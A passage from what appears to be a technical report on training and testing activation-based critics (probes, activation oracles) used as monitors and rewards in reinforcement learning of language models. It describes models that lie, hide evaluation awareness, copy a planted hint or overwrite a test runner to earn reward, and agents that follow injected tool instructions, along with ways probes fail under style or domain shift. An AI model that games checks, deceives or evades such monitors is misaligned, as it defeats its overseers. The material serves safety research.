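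Even a linear probe can overfit. With 4,096 weights and a bias, it can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 examples, even with random labels. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the property, so developers need the penalty on large weights as well as fresh test data.

Predicting whether a model will solve a problem may require only a small part of its hidden state. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* trained a small network V to make this prediction. During an attempt, training minimises the square of γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}), the change between successive predictions, where s_t is the hidden state at step t and γ discounts later rewards. At the end, it minimises the square of r − V(s_T), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers then removed the inputs to V with the smallest weights. Predictions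 stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the hidden state's entries, which the paper calls value neurons.

When researchers set the top 1% of these entries to zero in one early layer at a time, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Zeroing random entries had almost no effect. Factual recall, which they tested for only one layer, changed by less than four points. These results suggest that the entries play a role in reasoning, but the paper cautions that they may overlap with entries that have unusually large activations. In one layer, zeroing entries picked by a general pruning method also lowered accuracy by 27 points.

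Value neurons predicted success only modestly well before the model began to answer, with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full state and 0.62 for question length alone. The 0.67 figure used the best pruning level in each case. A second sparse set, which the paper calls dopamine neurons, tracked how much each paragraph changed the chance of success. Using a probe of this kind to choose among four possible next paragraphs gave an average accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice. A critic built this way could score each step of a rollout as well as the whole.

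Small readers fail when the pretrained features lack the information they need. To judge an agent's actions, a critic needs Q(s, a), the expected success of taking action a in situation s. *Can Language Models Be Critic Functions?*, a blog post, explains that a model may represent what is on a phone's screen without representing what a tap will do. Its features then barely change with the action, so Q(s, a₁) ≈ Q(s, a₂), and the critic can only estimate how promising the situation is. The post cites Digi-Q, a method for training device-control agents. Agents trained with a critic on off-the-shelf features succeeded on 31.9% of web-shopping tasks, little better than the policy that collected the data, which succeeded on 25.0%.

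Digi-Q addressed this by first fine-tuning the model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, then freezing it and training a small critic on the new features. Success rose to 58.0%, but the critic reads the adapted model's states rather than the policy's own. Most of this evidence comes from images. The post suggests that features may already reflect actions in text, where actions are themselves tokens. This is consistent with *Represented but Not Used*, in which a linear readout correctly ranked a language-model agent's actions.

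### One score or several

A response can conceal something without stating a falsehood, but a single critic of dishonesty would combine the two in one score. *AgentDecept* (2026) trains separate logistic probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, and each probe's highest token score becomes its score for an agent's whole run. Separate scores let developers choose how heavily to penalise each property. But each probe needs its own labels, and real examples of concealment and equivocation were so scarce that a language model had to write more.

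A critic can also use separate probes for separate stages. Prasad and colleagues use one probe to locate factual claims and another to classify them as supported or false, and they found this split crucial for reliable detection. Locating the claim first largely avoids the dilution problem, because the classifier reads only the tokens of the claim.

Several critics for the same property can be combined into an ensemble, and researchers working on toxicity have used ten probes at once. If each of K critics has error variance v, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, their average has error variance v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]. Ten critics with independent errors would cut the variance by 90%, but with a correlation of 0.8 they would cut it by only 18%. Probes that share labels and activations are likely to share many of their mistakes. An ensemble of penalised logistic regressions needs members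 trained on different data or layers, because refitting from different random starts leads to the same single best solution.

A neural probe's performance varies with its initial weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which reduced their weighted test error by 0.008 on average. Changing the architecture had a larger effect: moving from a mean-pooled linear probe to the best design reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.025. They also combined a probe with a language model that classified only the prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain. Using the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

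### Reading a judge instead of its rating

A judge model's internal states also contain information that its written rating leaves out. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better and the worse response the same rating in about 42% of pairs. Tied ratings would give GRPO little training signal if they were used as rewards.

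One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, Σ k·p(k). Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. Developers can also ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes", or fit a linear probe to the judge's activations just before it gives its rating. All three methods give the same score every time for the same input.

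Averaged ratings and "yes" probabilities picked the better response at least as often as written ratings, with gains of up to five percentage points. But the "yes" probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so they matched graded human scores poorly. Probes were most useful when a judge's output probabilities were unreliable. One model specially trained as a judge could not follow the new prompts at all, but a probe still recovered a usable score from its internal states. When a judge's probabilities are reliable, averaging the ratings provides much of the benefit without any labels.

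### Critics that answer in words

A probe answers only the question its labels pose. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in the copy's prompt, followed by a question, and add an activation vector v to the copy's own state h at each placeholder:

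h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The copy then trains on about a million examples, which include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of nearby text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

Developers can turn an answer into a critic score by comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. *Telling FIBS* uses P(No)/(P(Yes) + P(No)) as a second measure alongside a probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, presents the options in both orders, and averages the results to offset any preference for the last option.

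Oracles can recover some information that the text does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

Later tests were less favourable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from reconstructing nearby text or from what the oracle had learned in its own pretraining. On three tasks where nearby text could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. The accompanying post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports an AUC of 0.60 for detecting sycophancy from a whole response. A probe reached 0.77, but it was evaluated on its own training data. Another test used identical text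 from runs in which the model either had or lacked the information it needed, and the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also treats such shortcuts as an unsolved problem for models that describe activations. A simple check is to ask the oracle the same question without activations and see whether its answer changes.

Training an oracle on the model it will judge can make the oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) also uses models that hint at secret words. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although a linear probe could still find the word in their internal states. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret. If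 developers keep retraining an oracle on a changing policy, the oracle could fail to report traits that the policy always has.

Natural language autoencoders are trained without labelled questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation h in text z, and another to rebuild the activation from the text. Training minimises ‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The descriptions helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 represented that it was under evaluation without mentioning it. But they also contain false details, and a separate grader would have to score them before they could serve as a critic.

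The training objective rewards descriptions that tell activations apart, so a description can score well even if some of its claims are false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether rebuilding the activation from a description could reveal false claims. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations compatible with it, not just a single reconstruction. In three model families, this slowed the growth of false claims during training without making the descriptions less useful.

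## Testing the critic before it is used in training

A monitor can fit its labels well and still be a poor critic. Developers can find most faults before using it in training. They can start with tests on data they already have, then run tests that need new rollouts and labels.

### Ranking accuracy

Testing usually starts with the AUC on held-out examples. If it is near 0.5, the probe is doing little better than chance, and developers should revisit the labels, the layer or the tokens. A high AUC is harder to interpret, because a probe can reach it without detecting the intended property.

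A probe can score well on a test because the test data overlap with its training data. If both contain rollouts of the same prompt, the probe may simply recognise the prompt, so all rollouts of a prompt belong on the same side of the split. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study of probes as alarms for language-model agents, Gao (2026) found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in its training set. In that case the overlap did not inflate the probe's AUC, which was 0.942 on the unseen requests and 0.934 on the full set.

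The choice of examples can also create a shortcut. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, fitted probes that predict whether a video model has already received the footage it needs to answer a question. When all the negative examples came from before that footage, a baseline given only the elapsed time reached an AUC of 0.950. Taking negative examples from both before and after the footage reduced the baseline's AUC to 0.527, while probes on seven models still reached 0.733 to 0.905.

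A stricter test combined two questions with two clips from the same video, where each clip answered only one of the questions. Every question and every clip appears once in a positive example and once in a negative one, so a probe that uses only the question or only the clip scores 0.5. The probe tested scored 0.727. A critic for coding agents could be tested in the same way, by placing each of the reports "all tests pass" and "one test fails" after a log where all the tests passed and after a log where one failed. To succeed, the critic would have to compare the report with the log.

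Developers should also break the result down by what the model actually did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* used such a breakdown to identify probes that reacted to deceptive instructions rather than to lying itself. Their AUC was at least 0.998 both for lies and for correct answers given despite an instruction to lie.

### Calibration

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a training reward depends on their size. A critic is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are lies. The usual check sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score, p̄_b, with its share of lies, ȳ_b:

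calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. This measure can make a useless critic look good. Suppose half of the test answers are lies. A critic that scores every answer 0.5 has a calibration error of 0, while one that gives every lie 0.9 and every honest answer 0.1 has an error of 0.1. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, and lower is better. It ranks the two critics correctly, giving the first 0.25 and the second 0.01. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of calibration in language-model judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss for this reason. It also warns that the binned error depends on the choice of bins.

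Critics commonly overstate the risk of a lie because they learned from equal numbers of lies and honest answers. If lies make up only 1% of real rollouts but otherwise resemble those in the training data, developers can correct this by adding ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, to the score before applying the logistic function. The answer that scored 1.6 in the opening example then has a 5% probability of being a lie, instead of 83%. Its penalty at a weight of 0.5 falls from 0.415 to 0.024. Developers who recalibrate a critic therefore also have to choose its weight again.

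Developers can recalibrate a critic by fitting a and c in σ(az + c) to fresh labels, where z is the raw score. If a is positive, the ranking stays the same. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) used recalibration to reduce a hallucination detector's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.031. It chose the coefficients and the threshold on validation data and kept the test data for the final measurement.

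Good calibration often does not last when the data change, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes, but the critic may still rank answers just as well. If a new subject raised every raw score by 3, for example, the AUC would stay the same, but an honest answer that used to score 0.12 would now score 0.73. Developers therefore need to repeat the calibration check on the policy's own rollouts and in new domains.

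### Error rates at the threshold

Some critics apply a penalty only when the score passes a threshold. For these critics, developers need the true-positive and false-positive rates at that threshold and an estimate of how common the behaviour is. Suppose 1% of a policy's 10,000 rollouts are dishonest, and the critic has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 dishonest rollouts and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/189, or about 48%.

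| Share of dishonest rollouts | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. If training makes dishonesty rarer, a growing majority of the critic's flags will be false. The critic would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 90% precision when 1% of rollouts are dishonest.

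If developers subtract one point for every flag, more than half of the penalties in the 1% case go to honest rollouts. If the false flags were random, an honest rollout would still lose only 0.01 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a dishonest one, so training would favour honesty, with some added noise. But a critic's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. If all 99 false flags went to the same 200 honest answers about fraud, those answers would lose about half a point on average, and the policy might learn to avoid the subject.

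A critic with a high AUC can still have poor error rates at the chosen threshold. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark where text returned by a tool contains malicious instructions, and let the agent attempt each case ten times. One probe had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instructions at least once. Another probe had a false alarm rate of 18.7% at a threshold meant to allow 10%. The test had slightly fewer positive cases than planned, but chance alone would rarely produce so many false alarms.

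Developers also need to count errors per penalized unit. If the penalty applies to a whole rollout, they need to count how many rollouts are wrongly flagged, because the error rate per step doesn't determine that number. Suppose a critic scores each step of an agent's work and has a 5% false-positive rate per step. An honest rollout of ten steps has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If the errors cluster in the same rollouts, the chance could be as low as 5%.

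*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a similar problem with a robot monitor. OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Covering part of the image reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. In a retrospective analysis of the failed episodes, a linear probe distinguished the steps shortly before failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972. But with a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean episodes (those with nothing covering the image), the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA also fails in many clean episodes. However, the threshold was based on these same episodes, so the warning rate on new ones could be higher.

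Setting a reliable threshold takes many examples without the property. Suppose developers place it at the highest score among m independent honest rollouts. The probability that its true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability below 5%, they need

m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 honest rollouts for a false-positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent, so they count as one. The formula does not guarantee that the critic will catch any lies at that threshold. Another of Gao's tests, with an agent that operates a website, had only 23 independent negative cases for calibration. The method set no threshold, so it raised no false alarms, and Gao does not count this as a success.

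Developers may also want to choose among critics by their performance near the threshold. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to rank examples well only where false-positive rates were below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its true-positive rate at the 10% setting rose from 0.778 to 0.811, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where the true-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.574.

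### The policy's own text

The test examples may come from another model or from a model told to lie, but in training the critic will score whatever the policy writes. Developers should sample rollouts from the current policy, using the same prompts and sampling settings as in training, and label some of them. A surprising number of flags is an early sign of failure. If the critic flags 1% of honest test answers but 8% of the policy's rollouts, either the policy lies often or the critic wrongly flags honest answers because of the policy's writing style. Labelling a sample of the flagged rollouts would show which.

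Measuring precision this way takes fairly few labels, but measuring the true-positive rate takes many more. In the example above with 10,000 rollouts, developers could find the 48% precision by labelling the 189 flagged ones. The 10 missed lies are scattered among the 9,811 unflagged rollouts, and a random sample of 500 of these would include none of the lies about 60% of the time. Developers can label more of the rollouts that score just below the threshold, or mix in lies that they asked the policy to tell. The requested lies may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones, so the true-positive rate measured on them is probably too high.

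Even a harmless change in style can make a probe fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained a probe on plain answers from Gemma 3 27B, then instructed the model to write in eight other styles, including pirate talk, formal academic prose and sarcasm. The average AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. For the 4-billion-parameter version, it fell only to 0.759, apparently because that model followed the style instructions less closely.

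For the 27B model, adding four of the styles to the probe's training data gave an average AUC of 0.983 on the other four. The paper concludes that narrow training data caused the fragility. But the probe in this second experiment read a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already reached 0.921 on the same four styles. The change of layer may explain much of the recovery. Reinforcement learning can also change a policy's style, so developers need to repeat this test as training proceeds.

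### New domains

Training prompts may cover subjects and kinds of misconduct that the critic's labelled data does not. The simplest test is to leave a whole domain out of the critic's training data and measure its AUC on that domain. For Gemma 3 27B, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained a probe on instructed lies about facts, which it detected almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.460 on deception in role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's measured beliefs. An AUC of 0.147 means that the honest answer receives the higher lie score in about 85% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, so a critic with that fault would mostly penalise honesty. Retraining the probes at the layer best suited to each new domain did not help on average.

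A single critic may not work well for every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best universal probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because they chose the matches after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggest that developers could achieve it if they know the type in advance. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which types of deception concern them and use probes made for those types.

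Thresholds need to be tested separately in new domains. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compared ways of setting them for robot monitors. One method always produced a threshold, but it met its false-positive target in only 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Another method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. On unfamiliar tasks, it met its targets far more often than the first method, though its mathematical guarantee does not cover those tasks.

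Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini probes show how to build a test set for a critic. Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds using short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. They then tested the probes on multi-turn conversations, long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that closely resembled attacks. For a critic that detects lying, the harmless lookalikes would be honest answers about fraud, fiction with dishonest characters, and sincere mistakes.

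### What the critic adds to the output

A critic can pass all these tests and still only duplicate a simpler check of the output. One small experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with an answer checker that also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt gave as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint identified every copied answer. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98.

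The experimenter then changed the checker to require several lines of working, which could have led the model to disguise its copying. Instead the model learned to calculate honestly, so it never cheated in the way that might have made a probe useful. This was a single run of a very small model, but it suggests that developers should try a simple program or an output judge before building a critic.

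When the output check is a number, such as the model's confidence, developers can measure what the critic adds with a partial correlation. This is the correlation that remains between critic score s and outcome y after removing what a third quantity, c, predicts about both:

r(s, y | c) = [r(s, y) − r(s, c) r(y, c)] / √[(1 − r(s, c)²)(1 − r(y, c)²)]

Suppose a probe's score correlates at 0.50 with the model's errors and at −0.60 with the model's confidence, and errors correlate at −0.70 with confidence. Controlling for confidence, the correlation between the score and errors falls to 0.14, so most of what the probe appeared to detect was low confidence.

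In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) applied this method to token loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the actual next token. On the smallest GPT-2 model, a linear probe's rank correlation with the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the activations. Controlling for the top choice's probability accounted for almost all of the fall. Across 14 models, the same two controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation.

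A correlation of 0.140 remained when Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small network that read the last layer, so some of the remaining signal did not come from the output. But its practical value was modest. When the probe and a confidence check each flagged 10% of tokens, the errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.8% of all errors, compared with 8.1% for a random choice of tokens. On confidently stated falsehoods, probes on three other models did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57. Token loss differs from dishonesty, so a critic that detects lies could gain more or less from reading activations.

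Developers can also group answers with similar confidence and compare critic scores within each group. When Ben-Ami and colleagues did this, their probe still had an AUC of 0.688 to 0.757.

Probes sometimes provide a useful improvement over methods that do not use activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a language model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for a combination of measures that did not use activations. At a 10% false-positive rate, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive cases, while the other measures missed 86%. On requests where a mistake could do serious harm, Gao found that adding a probe to a text classifier raised the true-positive rate from 0.38 to 0.64 at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. Adding a probe did not help on AgentDojo.

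The comparison is fair only if the output check is good. Because a frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, a sufficiently capable reader of the text could in principle match any critic that uses them. Such a critic may still need fewer labels or less computation, so developers should compare both of these as well as accuracy.

### Correlation and cause

A probe can have a high AUC because its direction correlates with lying, even if that direction plays no part in producing lies. For example, if the lies in a dataset are longer than the honest answers, a direction that represents length will separate them. Another direction might represent that the model has just lied, without influencing whether it lies.

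To test for a cause, researchers change the activations while the model runs and measure what it does. Adding a multiple of the probe's weights, h′ = h + αw, tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour. To test whether the behaviour depends on the direction, they remove it:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/‖w‖²] w

For the three-number activation in the opening example, w·h is 2.6 and ‖w‖² is 2.66, so h′ is about (−0.67, −0.71, 1.61). The weighted sum is now zero, and the critic score falls from 0.83 to σ(−1.0), or 0.27. This fall follows from the arithmetic whatever the direction represents, so evidence that the direction plays a causal role in lying would have to come from a change in how often the model lies.

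If adding the direction makes the model lie but removing it has no effect, the direction can cause lies, though the model may also produce them in other ways. Mahato and Ren describe what a convincing test would need, but they did not run one on OpenVLA. Researchers should find the direction on one set of tasks, then show that it changes actions and outcomes on other tasks in the predicted way. Random directions of the same size should not have the same effect. It also helps to check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, since a badly disrupted model may lie less only because it no longer gives coherent answers.

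Even a direction that affects lying may represent something broader, such as obedience. Strengthening an obedience direction would make a model lie more when it is told to lie, but perhaps not otherwise. Researchers can check for this by using prompts that do not ask for lies, and by testing directions for style and verbosity in the same way.

Testing whether removing the critic's direction reduces lying matters most when the critic reads the policy's own activations. If removing the direction lowers the critic's score without reducing lying, training could do the same. A critic that reads the policy's text through a frozen copy of the model can use a direction that is only a by-product of lying, as long as that direction continues to accompany lies in the text.

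## Connecting the critic score to training

Once a critic has passed its tests, developers can use it at several points in training. They might run it just once to clean a dataset, or add its score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that every update pushes the policy's activations towards a better score. The options below are ordered from the least direct pressure on the activations to the most.

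| Entry point | When the critic runs | What its score changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Before training | Which examples the policy learns from |
| Choosing preference pairs | Before training | Which response in a pair counts as better |
| Selecting among samples | At every step | Which rollouts contribute to the update |
| Estimating the expected reward | At every step | How noisy the updates are, but not their average direction |
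| Changing the reward | At every step | Which rollouts training makes more likely |
| Adding a penalty to the loss | At every step | The activations themselves |

### Filtering data

The gentlest option is to score the training examples in advance and remove the worst. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this with the preference pairs behind OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published their data and intermediate checkpoints. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all harmful requests. DPO made it comply with 7.6% of those that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, though it still refused most of the same requests without one.

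To trace the cause, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the weakness. For each prompt they took a harmful and a harmless response, ran both through the model as it was before DPO, and subtracted the harmless response's average activations from the harmful one's. The mean of these differences is a direction, v, which they obtained in much the same way as a probe's weights from contrastive pairs. They then computed the same kind of difference, d, between the chosen and the rejected response in each of the 378,341 preference pairs. A pair's critic score is the cosine similarity of the two:

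(v·d)/(‖v‖‖d‖)

The score is 1 when d points the same way as v and −1 when it points the opposite way. A high score suggests that training on that pair with DPO would move the policy towards harmful compliance.

In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response typically carried out a harmful request and the rejected one refused it. One of the top five pairs in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web account of the same work, has a prompt requesting a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance. The dataset's creators had sampled responses from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and it sometimes graded compliance above refusal.

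Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe scored highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating DPO lowered the rate of harmful compliance from 7.6% to 2.9%. Ranking the pairs with a language-model judge instead gave 3.6%, and a gradient-based method gave 5.8%. But when only 3,000 pairs were removed, both methods did better than the probe. The confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. Removing random pairs left rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, so a gap of about one percentage point between two methods may be due to chance.

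Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the same 30,000 pairs lowered harmful compliance further, to 1.7%. But the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, and it refused more harmless requests. Swapping 30,000 random pairs had almost as large an effect on both, and lowered harmful compliance to 5.0%, so some of the benefit of swapping did not depend on the probe's choices. In a third approach, Xiao and Aranguri found which of the 20 source models had supplied an unusual share of the high-scoring pairs, and dropped all the data from the worst four. The best version of this approach cut harmful compliance to 1.2% without lowering the mathematics score.

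Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 prompts, for which Xiao and Aranguri sampled about 3.2 million responses (100 from each of two checkpoints to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the format instruction). The evidence also covers only one family of models and one behaviour. Filtering still has a clear attraction as a way of using a critic, because the policy never trains against the score and so has no opportunity to learn how to change it.

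### Choosing preference pairs

Researchers have used lie detectors to label preference pairs for DPO. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not yet undergone alignment training. They prompted it to reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier initially labeled 23% of its replies toxic.

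Wehner and Fritz fitted linear probes to layer 20 activations averaged over each reply. They trained each probe on 500 replies labeled by the same text classifier. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reply with the lowest toxicity score from the probe became the chosen response, and the one with the highest became the rejected response. They then used the standard DPO loss with β = 0.1.

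Toxicity fell to 14% when one probe chose the pairs, to 15% when the average score of ten probes was used, and to 11% when the text classifier chose them. The classifier had an advantage because it also graded the final replies. Wehner and Fritz had not expected probes to do better than the classifier, since toxicity is easy to detect in text. They chose toxicity as a convenient test case for methods that might later help with deception.

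Each method had only one training run and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies. Even the fall from 23% to 14% is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of replies are independent samples. The experiment shows that a probe's choices can produce workable preference data, but it gives only a rough idea of how well that data works.

### Selecting among samples

A critic can also filter new rollouts as the policy produces them. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used one to discourage reasoning models from continuing to write after they have settled on an answer. They cut off a model's reasoning at each step, told it to answer immediately, and found the earliest step at which the answer was right. They labeled every later step as padding, then trained a probe to predict the labels from the activations of a frozen copy of the model.

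If r is a rollout's task reward, p̄ the probe's average score over its steps and τ a threshold, the filter uses the reward

r̃ = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average. The filter then sets this advantage to zero for every flagged rollout. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct and earn 1 point each, and the probe flags one of them. The flagged rollout's reward drops to 0, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The unflagged correct answer now has an advantage of 0.75 before scaling, up from 0.5 without the filter. The flagged answer has an advantage of 0 instead of −0.25, so it becomes less likely only because other answers become more likely.

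The clearest result came from programming contest problems, where the share of solutions that the probe rated as padded fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. Because training had used the same probe, Parekh and Goyal also had GPT-4.1 judge 100 solutions from each model without access to the probe's scores. It rated 73% of solutions from the model trained with the filter as free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary GRPO. A length penalty shortened the reasoning more than the filter did but raised the padded share to 37.4%, so the filter was not simply rewarding brevity. In the three other domains, the changes were smaller and the confidence intervals overlapped.

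The filter's effect on accuracy is unclear. The best score during training was higher with the filter (37% against 30%), but the final model solved four fewer of the 131 test problems (18.3% against 21.4%). The pass through the frozen copy took about 0.32 seconds per rollout, while a comparable policy update took 0.53 seconds.

### Estimating the expected reward

POISE, the algorithm from Choi and colleagues, reads the policy's own states at every step, yet gives the policy no systematic reason to change them. Let b be the expected reward that POISE predicts and subtracts, π(y) the probability that the policy produces rollout y, and ∇ the gradient, the direction of change in the policy's weights that raises a quantity fastest. If b does not depend on y, its average contribution to the update is

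E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

The argument fails if the probe predicts from the states of the rollout that it is helping to score. In the extreme case, a probe could infer each rollout's exact reward from its states. Reward minus prediction would then be zero for good and bad rollouts alike, and the policy would learn nothing. POISE avoids this by swapping the predictions for its two independent rollouts of each prompt. With rewards R₁ and R₂, and predictions g₁ and g₂ from the states of each rollout, the advantages are

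A₁ = R₁ − g₂ and A₂ = R₂ − g₁

If the first rollout succeeds and the second fails, with g₁ = 0.6 and g₂ = 0.7, the advantages are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The probe's training target for each rollout is the other rollout's reward, so it learns how well the policy does on the prompt instead of how to grade that rollout's answer.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.1% with POISE, but only to 40.7% without the swap, when each rollout used a prediction from its own states. PPO, which uses a separate critic, reached 49.3%.

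Another benefit comes from the number of prompts in a batch. With a budget of B rollouts and m rollouts per prompt, the variance of the update is

(W + mP)/B

where W is the variation between rollouts of the same prompt and P is the variation between prompts. Fewer rollouts per prompt therefore mean less noise, as long as the predictions stay equally good. In training on six kinds of task, POISE used two rollouts per prompt and DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, used eight. POISE averaged 58.1% against 56.8% over 17 benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, and 49.9% against 48.0% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A method that also used two rollouts, but subtracted the other rollout's actual reward instead of a prediction, scored 56.4% and 48.3%. The probe itself thus seems to be worth about one and a half points. In earlier tests on mathematics alone, Choi and colleagues found no gain in accuracy over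 DAPO for Qwen3-4B, but training took 36 hours instead of 49.

### Changing the reward

Subtracting a weighted critic score from the reward changes what the policy learns to do if the weight is large enough. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a coding task in which a program earns 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the model can cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests.

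Suppose a group of four rollouts earns 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first rollout cheats and has a critic score of 0.9. The second is an honest solution, the other two are honest failures, and all three have scores of 0.1. With R for the reward, c for the critic score, λ for the penalty weight and a bar for the group average, the advantage of rollout i before scaling is

(R_i − R̄) − λ(c_i − c̄)

The average reward is 2.0 and the average critic score is 0.3, so the cheat's advantage is 1.5 − 0.6λ, where λ is the weight on the critic score. With a weight of 2, the penalty lowers the cheat's reward by 1.8, but its advantage is still 0.3, so GRPO makes cheating more likely. The advantage becomes negative only when the weight exceeds 2.5. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change an advantage's sign, so it does not help.

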